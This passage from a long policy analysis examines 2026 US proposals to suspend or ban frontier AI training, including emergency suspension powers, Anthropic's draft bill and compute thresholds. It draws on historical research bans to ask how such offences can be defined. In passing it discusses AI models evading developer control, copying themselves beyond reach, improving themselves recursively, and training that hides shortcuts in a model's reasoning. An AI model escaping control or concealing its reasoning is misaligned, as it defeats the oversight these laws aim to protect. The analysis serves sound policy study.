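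The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending *risk*, so a model that poses a serious risk today might qualify even if nobody expects the harm for months. A court might read the definition more narrowly.

Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville computer scientist who doubts that people could control superintelligence, called the bill a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, it will lapse.

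A second House bill that appeared on 23 July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power to order companies to slow or shut down models, Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported. Companies would have to keep the technical means to do this. The published descriptions concern systems that already exist, so this bill too would probably not affect a planned training run. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were drafting another bill in September, Semafor reported. Cruz said it was about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats.

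### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers. The bill resembles the FRONTIER Act in many ways, but it would require a judge to approve any suspension. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which draws on Politico's report, gives the fullest account.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies a suspension | More than 50 people killed or severely injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
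| Sources of the harm | Cyberattack, biological weapons, or a model evading its developer's control | These, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and unsupervised acts equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Who orders the suspension | A federal judge in Washington, DC, at the Commerce Department's request | The Commerce Secretary |
| Evaluator's deadline for reporting an imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |

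The government could act before the harm happened, but it would have to show that the harm was foreseeable and imminent. None of this year's known incidents killed anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. To suspend OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen.

Judges can issue urgent orders within hours, so the extra delay may be modest. The burden of proof probably matters more. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince an independent judge before it acted. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first, and a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Anthropic has an interest in the stricter test because the public lost access to two of its models for nearly three weeks in June. Both texts would also stop other officials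 from using different powers to halt a model over an imminent danger, which would probably have made that month's export-control order much harder to defend.

The draft is narrower than the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Anthropic said then that it was more confident about some parts of the framework than others. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations and treated AI-accelerated AI research as a fourth catastrophic risk. The grounds for suspension reported in October don't include that risk, so a judge could not intervene solely because a company was running a fully automated research programme.

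Anthropic's spokesperson described the power as a way to block or deter dangerous deployments. The power almost certainly couldn't stop a training run before it starts, because nobody could yet evaluate the model or show that its danger was imminent. The Straits Times reported that Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

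### Harm inside the company

Supporters of a ban reply that this testing may come too late, because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company that trains it. The events of July support this argument. S. 2938 is the least suited to this problem because it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so a company could run a model on its own servers for a year without deploying it.

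The FRONTIER Act goes much further. Large developers would have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, and they would have to send the government a summary of the risks, normally every three months. Verifiers would examine internal use as well as release, and the Secretary could suspend either. These rules would at least have opened OpenAI's internal testing to outside scrutiny.

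They would take a while to start, however. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year to hire a verifier once the first one with room for clients was licensed. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and officials took all 180 days, compulsory assessment would begin in the summer of 2028 at the earliest. The emergency power would be available sooner, but the Secretary might have to use it without warnings from verifiers.

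A verifier could recommend repairs, but the bill imposes no separate penalty for ignoring the advice. The developer would only have to explain its response within 14 days. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill could be amended fairly easily to add them, which would address part of the complaint without forbidding any training.

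The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident also begins only when the developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, so the government could have heard about it more than two weeks after it began. That may be soon enough for a break-in that engineers can contain and repair, but it would be too late if a system had already copied itself beyond anyone's reach, which is the case Sanders and Casar have in mind.

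## Can the forbidden act be defined?

Each of these proposals would become a sentence in a statute, and a company's lawyers would have to decide before a training run whether that sentence covered it. Governments have little experience writing such bans for AI, but much more writing bans on research in medicine, biology and weapons, where drafters tried several kinds of wording with very different results.

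### Britain's cloning offence

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 put embryo research under a licensing authority and defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". Six years later, scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep without fertilising an egg. They replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult sheep's cell and stimulated the egg to divide, a method called cell nuclear replacement. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued that the Act did not apply to human embryos made this way.

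On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed with Quintavalle. In *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001), Mr Justice Crane held that a cloned cell could not meet the definition, so human cloning was lawful and needed no licence. spiked's *Phoney debate about cloning* (2001) describes the alarm that Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, might come to Britain to offer cloning to women. The government introduced a bill on 22 November, and it became law on 4 December.

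The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", with up to ten years in prison. The offence was defined without reference to cloning. A prosecutor had to prove the physical act and how the embryo was created, but not any intention to copy a person. There seem to have been no prosecutions, but this is little evidence of how well the offence was drafted, because nobody has verifiably cloned a baby.

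The ban was clear but narrow. Making a cloned embryo for research remained lawful, as ministers intended, and for about nine weeks nobody needed a licence to do it. The Court of Appeal brought cloned embryos under the licensing rules in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld its decision in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). The judges reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate all live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to make one. Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* points out that the ruling merely confirmed what the government had always assumed the law to be.

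Although the Lords read generously the definition that brought research under a licence, they read the 1990 Act's outright ban literally. The ban was on replacing the nucleus of a cell of an *embryo*, which was how Parliament had expected cloning to work. ICLR's *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003) records that the second question before the court was whether the ban covered the new technique. The judges held that it didn't, because the new technique replaces the nucleus of an unfertilised *egg*. If a legislature names the wrong technique in an AI ban, a court probably won't correct it.

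Australia banned the result instead of the act. Its *Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002* defines a clone as an embryo that is "a genetic copy of another living or dead human" and excludes embryos created by ordinary fertilisation. It also counts as an embryo one whose development began "by other means", which would have defeated Quintavalle's argument. But banning the result means a court has to decide what counts as a copy. A cloned embryo inherits a little DNA from the egg, so the Act had to add that copying the genes in the nucleus is enough.

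A ban on starting a training run above a certain size resembles the British offence because it describes something a person does at a known time. A ban on building superintelligence resembles the Australian offence, except that nobody has a test for superintelligence as good as comparing two DNA samples.

### The 1976 list of forbidden experiments

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued guidelines on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Most experiments could go ahead in suitable laboratories. The guidelines told researchers not to:

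- clone DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms on an official list, or from certain cancer-causing viruses
- deliberately combine genes for making potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin
- create plant pathogens likely to be more virulent or to attack more species
- release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment
- give a microbe resistance to a drug that it was not known to acquire naturally, if this could make the drug less useful against disease

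They also barred work with more than ten litres of culture when the recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product, unless NIH approved an exception.

These items vary a lot in how much judgement they need. A biologist can look up whether a virus is on the official list, and anyone can measure ten litres. But deciding whether a change is "likely" to make a plant disease more virulent requires a prediction, and the experiment itself may be the only way to test it.

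A 1980 dispute shows the advantage of the first kind. Ian Kennedy, a virologist at the University of California, San Diego, had permission to clone Sindbis virus, but colleagues reported that his laboratory had cloned Semliki Forest virus, a close relative that the guidelines did not allow at the time. People argued about how the virus got there and what Kennedy knew, but they had no need to argue about what the rule meant, because a laboratory test could identify the virus.

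The guidelines bound only scientists who took NIH money or whose institutions did. The agency could revise them without an act of Congress, and it relaxed them within three years. Vague wording does less harm in a grant condition than in a criminal statute, because a researcher who is unsure can ask the agency and the worst outcome is usually the loss of funding.

The closest AI equivalent would be a list of specific training practices. Scoring a model's written reasoning and training on particular sets of virus data are good candidates for the list. "Recursive self-improvement" would be a poor entry, for the same reason as "likely to be more virulent".

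### Purpose in the weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not list the agents it bans. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban does not name research. The drafters had little choice but to define the ban by purpose, since a vaccine laboratory needs the same anthrax as a weapons laboratory.

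In practice this left governments to judge their own motives. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a replica of a Soviet germ bomblet, without germs in it, to learn how well such a weapon would spread them. The US government called the work defensive and therefore lawful. Some officials had doubted this, and if another country had built the bomblet, the United States might well have called it a violation. The treaty's wording supports either conclusion, depending on what one believes about the motives of the people in charge.

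The quantity of a biological agent helps a little in judging its purpose. A few grams of anthrax might be for a vaccine, but several tonnes could hardly be. Quantity offers no such clue for an AI model, because a hospital and a poisoner can use the same set of weights.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a purpose test with lists. Its definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical, unless the chemical is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose. Three schedules name chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. The first schedule includes sarin and VX, and a country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on it. The third includes phosgene, which industry uses in large amounts to make plastics.

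The general definition of a chemical weapon covers chemicals that the drafters did not list in the schedules. Chlorine is on none of them, but a bomb filled with it is still a chemical weapon. The Novichok nerve agents were also unlisted when Russian operatives used one in Salisbury in March 2018. The attack was still a breach, and members added the agents to the first schedule the following year. The schedules give inspectors a defined set of chemicals to count.

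This is perhaps the most useful model for an AI law. A compute threshold makes a good schedule because it identifies whom to inspect, but a developer who trains something plainly dangerous just below it should still be guilty. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill instead makes a threshold of 10^25 operations part of the offence. That makes guilt easier to prove, but it lets a company avoid the pause by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24.

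### Research that "could lead to" a weapon

In November 1993 Congress barred the Energy Department from research and development that "could lead to" the production of a new low-yield nuclear weapon. Low-yield meant less than five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The provision was called the Spratt–Furse ban after two of its sponsors, John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse, who feared that a president would be more willing to use a small weapon.

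Banning research that "could lead to" a small nuclear weapon is attractive because a ban on production alone would let a laboratory finish the design and wait for the law to change. But almost any study of how a small nuclear explosion behaves could help someone design such a weapon. Congress therefore wrote exceptions for test devices, for making existing weapons safe and reliable, and for countering proliferation. Scientists whose work fell outside these exceptions had to guess whether it could lead to a small weapon.

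No new low-yield weapon entered production while the ban was in force. It's hard to know how much the ban contributed, since the United States was not building entirely new warheads of any size in those years. Linton Brooks, who ran the country's nuclear weapons laboratories for the Energy Department, told Congress in 2003 that the law had a chilling effect on research. He wanted the law repealed and had reason to stress the harm, but his complaint is consistent with its wording, because a careful laboratory director would stop well short of the line if nobody could say where it was.

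Congress repealed the ban in November 2003 but required the department to get specific approval before starting engineering development of a low-yield weapon. Nuclear weapons programmes divide their work into numbered phases, so officials could tell when engineering development began. The new rule was clearer but weaker, because it left all research before that phase lawful.

The clause on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" in the Sanders–Casar bill has the same structure as the 1993 ban, because it covers abilities that could lead to a forbidden result. It may be harder to apply, since physicists in 1993 knew what a low-yield weapon was and roughly how to build one, while no one has comparable knowledge of superintelligence.

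### The meaning of "develop" in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In their September summary, Sanders and Casar say nobody may "develop or deploy" superintelligence. American officials had a long dispute over the word "develop" in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to limit defences against nuclear missiles. Under Article V, neither side could "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

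Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told senators that year that "develop" did not include laboratory work. The ban applied once a prototype or a rough working model (a "breadboard model") left the laboratory for field testing. The negotiators drew the line there mainly because neither side wanted to be bound by a rule that the other could break undetected. Each would check the other mostly with satellites, which could photograph a missile range but not the inside of a laboratory.

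Smith's account tied the legal line to an event, and that reading stood for thirteen years. Ronald Reagan wanted to build a defence in space using lasers and other new technology. In October 1985 his administration adopted a new reading, which the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, defended. An agreed statement attached to the treaty dealt separately with systems based on "other physical principles", so Sofaer argued that the parties could develop and test those systems anywhere, but not deploy them. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating and ratification records and rejected his argument in 1987. Congress paid only for tests that fitted the older reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

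The word "laboratory" also caused trouble at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, where Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to confine work on space defences to laboratories for ten years. Ronald Reagan refused, and the talks collapsed largely over that point.

A superintelligence ban needs its own definition of when development begins. It could begin when a manager approves a plan, when engineers run the first small experiment, or when software first adjusts the weights in the main run. The ABM negotiators' reason for leaving out laboratory work is much less reassuring here, because a dangerous model, unlike a missile on a workbench, may be able to do harm without leaving the data centre where it was trained.

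### Vagueness and the word "experiment"

The vagueness doctrine, which comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, lets American judges strike down a criminal law that is too unclear. The Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law is void if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning. Such a law gives no fair warning and lets police and prosecutors decide what is criminal.

Four rulings applied this doctrine to bans on research. Experiments on fetuses became controversial in the early 1970s (Kinner, 1999, *Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue*), and many states outlawed them with very short statutes.

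A Louisiana law forbade anyone to "experiment" on a fetus unless the experiment was therapeutic for the fetus. In *Margaret S. v. Edwards* (1986), a federal appeals court found the word too vague because even doctors could not reliably distinguish an experiment from a test, and every standard test had once been an experiment. One of the three judges thought "experiment" was clear enough and would have struck the law down for other reasons.

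The Illinois statute, quoted in the full opinion in vLex's *Lifchez v. Hartigan*, was almost the same. It exempted in vitro fertilisation by name and made intentional violation a misdemeanour. Aaron Lifchez, who led a group of fertility doctors, complained that the legislature had not defined "experimentation" or "therapeutic". An experiment could mean research with no benefit to the patient, a treatment that doctors had not yet tested enough, or a procedure that was new only to the doctor performing it. The exemption didn't make clear whether a clinic could use a donor's egg or freeze an embryo. According to Leagle's *Lifchez v. Hartigan* (1990), the court struck the provision down on 26 April 1990 because it was vague and because it interfered with patients' reproductive choices.

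In Utah, a trial judge tried to save a similar ban by reading "experimentation" to mean procedures meant solely to increase a researcher's knowledge, with no therapeutic benefit to mother or child. The appeals court rejected this reading in *Jane L. v. Bangerter* (1995), saying that the judge had rewritten the statute and that his definition was itself unclear. It left open, for example, whether a procedure benefited the mother if it ended one pregnancy but taught her something that would help with the next.

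An Arizona law forbade "experimentation" and "investigation" using tissue from aborted fetuses but exempted "routine" pathological examinations. Patients with Parkinson's disease who hoped for tissue transplants joined doctors in challenging it. In *Forbes v. Napolitano* (2000), a federal appeals court held that all three quoted words were too vague, because a transplant could be an experiment or a treatment and it was unclear when a new examination became routine.

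Courts struck down these laws even though Illinois punished only intentional violations and Arizona required that a person act "knowingly". A doctor can know what she is doing to a patient without knowing whether a court will call it an experiment. The recklessness standard in the Sanders–Casar bill has the same limit. It protects an engineer who could not have known how capable a model would become, but does much less for one who knew everything about the training run and misread the statute.

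AI bans would not necessarily fail in the same way, though. Courts demand more precision when a vague law threatens a constitutional right, and in all four cases judges saw a threat to abortion or other reproductive choices. The Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. It has also said that laws regulating businesses can be worded more loosely than laws regulating the public, since businesses can be expected to study the law and ask officials what it means.

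*Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) is probably a better guide to how judges would treat a large AI company. A federal rule required lorries carrying explosives or inflammable liquids to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". A load of carbon disulphide exploded in a tunnel under the Hudson River and injured about 60 people. Boyce argued that the rule was too vague, but the Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the government had to prove a knowing violation. The Court also thought it fair that someone who goes "perilously close to an area of proscribed conduct" should bear the risk of crossing the line.

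A threshold of 10^25 operations would almost certainly survive a vagueness challenge. "Precursor characteristics" might survive if the law listed specific abilities, but would be at serious risk without such a list. "Self-improvement" is the hardest term to defend because, as with "experiment", what counts changes as new methods become routine, and automation that looked remarkable one year is an ordinary engineering tool the next.

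### A borderline training run

Suppose a company owns a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. To make the model better at programming, the company applies reinforcement learning for another 4 × 10^23 operations, a fiftieth of the original amount. An AI agent writes the code that scores the model's attempts. An engineer looks the code over, approves it and starts the run.

This is an ordinary way to work in 2026, and the proposals give strikingly different answers.

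| Proposal | Is the run forbidden? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar pause | Yes | The model is already above 10^25 |
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Probably not | Whose performance the model must exceed |
| Sanders–Casar precursor clause | Unclear | What it means for a system to modify its own functions |
| Khanna's ban on self-improvement | Probably not | Whether one approval is human involvement |
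| Amodei's waiting period | Depends on the facts | The age of the agent and the kind of model it is improving |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Yes | The further training exceeds 10^23 |
| Rule against training on written reasoning | Only if the scoring code reads the reasoning | The code itself |
| Purpose-based offences | No | The goal is better programming |

The pause gives the clearest answer, because reinforcement learning changes the weights and so modifies a covered system, however small the run is. This assumes that the threshold counts all of a system's training, which fits Stan's description of covered systems as those "trained on" that many operations. The new run alone would be 25 times too small. The testing bills would not apply whether the count included all training or only the new run. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier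 AI* explains that Hawley's bill starts at 10^26 operations, and that the Energy Secretary could change the definition only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

The two Sanders–Casar bans on capability are harder to define. In a blog post, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the software engineer Ganglani (2026) maintains that nothing on the market meets the definition of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Both can be right because the precursor clause covers more than the definition of superintelligence.

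The relevant trait for the company's training run is a system's ability to modify its own functions. If the agent is a different model from the one in training, it has modified something other than itself. If it is another copy of the same model, a prosecutor could argue that the model is rewriting itself, and a defence lawyer could reply that a copy is a separate system. The wording that Roll Call reports does not settle this.

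The engineer's approval may not matter either, because the clause concerns what a system is *able* to do, and an agent that can write scoring code has that ability whether or not somebody checks its work. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* adds that this happens "without human input", but that phrase is the reporter's, and a court would start from the words of the statute. A system might also be capable of working without human input even at a company that always requires it.

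Ganglani's best point is that self-improvement comes in degrees. Engineers have long used software to try different training settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step, and keep whichever works best. He calls this a weak form of self-improvement. An agent that writes and runs its own tests is a stronger form. A clause covering all of this would outlaw practices much older than ChatGPT.

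Khanna's planned bill concerns what happens during the run, so the engineer's role matters a great deal. Under the published summary, the ban doesn't apply because a person was involved. But suppose the engineer has 200 approvals to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. If she approves them all, the company has kept a human in the process but given up most of the control that the bill's title refers to. The summary doesn't define "involvement", and a prosecutor would want it to require more than a click.

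Amodei's rule avoids that question but raises others. If the agent is a frontier model finished last month, the rule would bar it from improving later frontier models. The same run would be lawful with a model from last year, even if the engineer never read any of the code. It's also unclear whether the model being trained counts as a frontier model. It is roughly the size of the original GPT-4 and well behind the frontier, but reinforcement learning might bring it closer. And if the scoring code rewarded honesty instead of good programming, the company could claim the exemption for safety research.

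Whether a training run breaks the rule on written reasoning depends on one checkable detail. If the agent added a line that penalised the model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, the run would break the rule, even though nobody at the company had asked for it. If the offence required intent, an engineer who missed the line would not be guilty.

Offences defined by the purpose of the training are nearly irrelevant to a run that trains a model to program. They would matter if the company were training a companion chatbot in Tennessee and legislators there had not dropped the felony of knowingly training AI to provide emotional support. Scoring code that rewarded warm and comforting replies would then be strong evidence that the company had knowingly trained the chatbot for that purpose.

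### What would settle the question

The full text of Khanna's bill would help most, if it defines human involvement. European data-protection law offers a starting point for such a definition. It restricts important decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing, and regulators have said that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision. The person must have the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. It held that an automatic credit score could itself count as the decision if a bank relied on it heavily, even though the bank made the final choice.

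An AI statute could borrow from both. It might require that a qualified employee set the goals of the scoring code, have enough time to examine it, and be free to reject it. The company would have to record how often employees rejected such code. An engineer who had approved 200 files a day for a year and never refused one would have trouble claiming that she controlled the process. These requirements would give a jury evidence to weigh, although they would not draw a perfectly sharp line.

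The superintelligence ban needs a named standard of human ability and an event that marks the start of development. That event could be the first weight update in a training run planned to exceed a stated size, since training software normally logs it. The new department could also answer companies' questions in advance with binding rulings, as American tax authorities already do for a fee. Judges are more forgiving of vague wording when a business could have asked the department what it meant.

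Legislators could test fairly cheaply how clear a draft is before they pass it. They could give engineers, prosecutors and defence lawyers descriptions of 50 real training runs, with the companies' names removed, and ask them separately whether the draft forbids each one. If nearly everyone agreed about the compute threshold but split evenly over self-improvement, the sponsors would know that the self-improvement clause was too unclear to carry a prison sentence. No sponsor appears to have published such a test.

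## Does a legal line hold when training methods change?

A threshold of 10^25 operations is easy to apply, but it limits the amount of computation used in training, while legislators worry about what a model can do. When methods stay the same, a larger training run on similar data normally produces a more capable model. But developers change their methods every year, so a threshold that separates dangerous models from harmless ones when a law passes may be badly wrong by the time a prosecutor relies on it.

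### Why computation is a loose guide to ability

Better training methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but does substantially better on a standard test of general knowledge.

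Reinforcement learning has weakened the connection further. OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until about September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for all later training. New methods for training models to reason then let developers cut pretraining computation roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's example, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training.

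A legal limit on training computation set between the amounts used for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, which is better at coding and search. This may be an exception, since Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the new methods. The comparison also leaves out the computation used for experiments, and OpenAI probably used more computation on GPT-5 overall.

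A model's abilities also depend on inference, the computation done when the model is used. A model that works on a problem for an hour can do things that it can't do in a second, so a model below the threshold might match one above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats this as a threat to the whole threshold approach, but notes that many techniques stop helping after a point and that a model at GPT-4's level might get no benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. The threshold laws surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attach no duties to inference.

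Distillation can transfer much of what a large "teacher" model learned to a smaller "student" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a company that trains a teacher above the compute threshold, never releases it, and sells a student that falls below the threshold. A ban on training would close this loophole better than a rule on release, because training the teacher would itself be an offence. But a developer could still distill a teacher trained before the ban.

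Companies can also combine smaller runs, such as by training several models separately and averaging their weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the computation behind every set of weights that goes into the merged model. Merging three models trained with 4 × 10^24 operations each would therefore produce one with a count of 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. The guidelines also count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer threw away. They don't count the training of a teacher model used in distillation, although distillation saves the most computation.

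### What a fixed threshold misses after three years

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed for a given ability falls. It puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. To estimate how much ability extra computation adds, it compares models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, where each generation shares a training recipe. It attributes the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. The central estimate is a sixfold fall each year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. Much of that range comes from the Llama comparison, since Llama 2 implied a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one.

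Other estimates of yearly algorithmic progress differ just as widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that come to about threefold or fourfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 16-fold to 60-fold, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. MIRI wants strict limits on AI, but its measure is arguably the most relevant one here, because a fixed threshold fails when latecomers can reproduce the leaders' results with little compute. Epoch AI found published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and its author's best guess was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

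The table applies some of these rates to an ability that takes 10^25 operations today. It assumes the H100 speed used earlier and a constant rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed after three years | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 7.5 × 10^24 | $10 million |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^23 | $510,000 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^22 | $64,000 |
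| Tenfold | 10^22 | $14,000 |
| Twentyfold | 1.25 × 10^21 | $1,700 |

At 300-fold a year, 15 minutes on one chip would be enough, which is a good reason to distrust the highest estimates when they are applied over several years.

The same run costs about $14 million today. If the cost falls threefold a year, thousands of small firms and many university departments could afford it by late 2029. If it falls sixfold a year, the run would cost about as much as an expensive car by then, and the number of possible offenders would depend on how many people had the skill. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could finish the run in 12 weeks at the sixfold rate but would need nearly two years at the threefold rate. These estimates cover a single successful run and exclude salaries, data and failed attempts, so fewer groups would be capable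 of it than the "costs" alone suggest.

There is some evidence that small groups benefit less than these rates suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and found that most had saved little compute. The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. This gain grew with the size of the training run. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one.

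If that pattern holds generally, part of the measured progress came from using existing methods in larger training runs, and developers who can't do large runs don't benefit from that part. A frontier model that already uses a transformer also won't become several times cheaper to copy each year unless researchers keep finding new improvements. But as Epoch AI points out, Gundlach and colleagues experimented at small scales and extrapolated upwards by about five orders of magnitude. They also mostly left out better data and reinforcement learning, which may account for much of the recent progress. A small group can get good data by copying a strong model's answers.

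### Ways of keeping the law up to date

The Sanders–Casar bill relies on yearly adjustment of its threshold, but whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. A law aimed at the most advanced models has to raise its threshold as the frontier moves, or it will soon cover ordinary products, while a ban aimed at a fixed danger has to lower its threshold because systems that pose the danger get cheaper to build. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues for lowering it, and thinks governments would also need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

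Yearly adjustment makes planning harder, since a company may order chips and buildings years before it uses them. The agency would also have to guess how fast to lower the threshold. If it lowered the threshold sixfold a year when the true rate was threefold, after three years the limit would be eight times too strict and would catch many harmless models. Even if the agency guessed correctly, the compute needed to train a dangerous model would fall three- to sixfold between reviews, so each year's threshold would have to be low enough to last until the next review. American law does allow something similar. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld the attorney general's power to add drugs temporarily to the list of controlled substances, and so to change what counts as a crime.

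A capability test measures the ability itself, so it does not require guesses about efficiency. But it gives developers much less certainty, because nobody can run it until a model exists. A ban could require tests at fixed points during training and make it an offence to continue after a failure. Developers would then know when they had to stop, but they could not know in advance whether they would be allowed to finish a run that might cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

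The EU combines a compute threshold with a judgement about a model's abilities. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable and so poses "systemic risk". The provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the threshold when changes in technology make this necessary.

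The Commission has so far been slow to update the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, but the Commission postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 operations and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

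Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, that means about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, or about $9 million of chip time. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently use that much computation, so the rule exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model.

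The one-third rule would work poorly as a ban. In Epoch's illustration, later training uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining and makes up for a tenfold cut in pretraining compute. An outsider who did the same later training on an open model would stay well below the one-third threshold.

The European approach also depends on its consequences being mild. The Commission lets providers estimate their computation to within 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may really have used slightly more than 10^25. That margin of error is tolerable when crossing the threshold leads to paperwork, but much less so if it could lead to prison. A designated company takes on its duties from the day the Commission notifies it, which works for safety testing but is too late to forbid training that has already finished. American prosecutors also couldn't easily copy the presumption, because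 American courts generally don't let a criminal law make the accused disprove part of the offence.

An expiry date is simpler to draft. It forces legislators to reconsider a definition that may have stopped working, and it tells companies when the current rule ends, though not what will follow. But a divided legislature may let a useful ban lapse, as happened in 2004 to America's 1994 ban on assault weapons. A compulsory review is less drastic. Australia's 2002 cloning ban required an independent review within three years, and in 2006 Parliament used the findings to permit some research on cloned embryos under licence, while keeping the ban on cloning babies. Even three years is a long interval for a compute threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell to a sixth each year, the threshold would be 216 times too high by then.

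### The 14-day limit on embryo research

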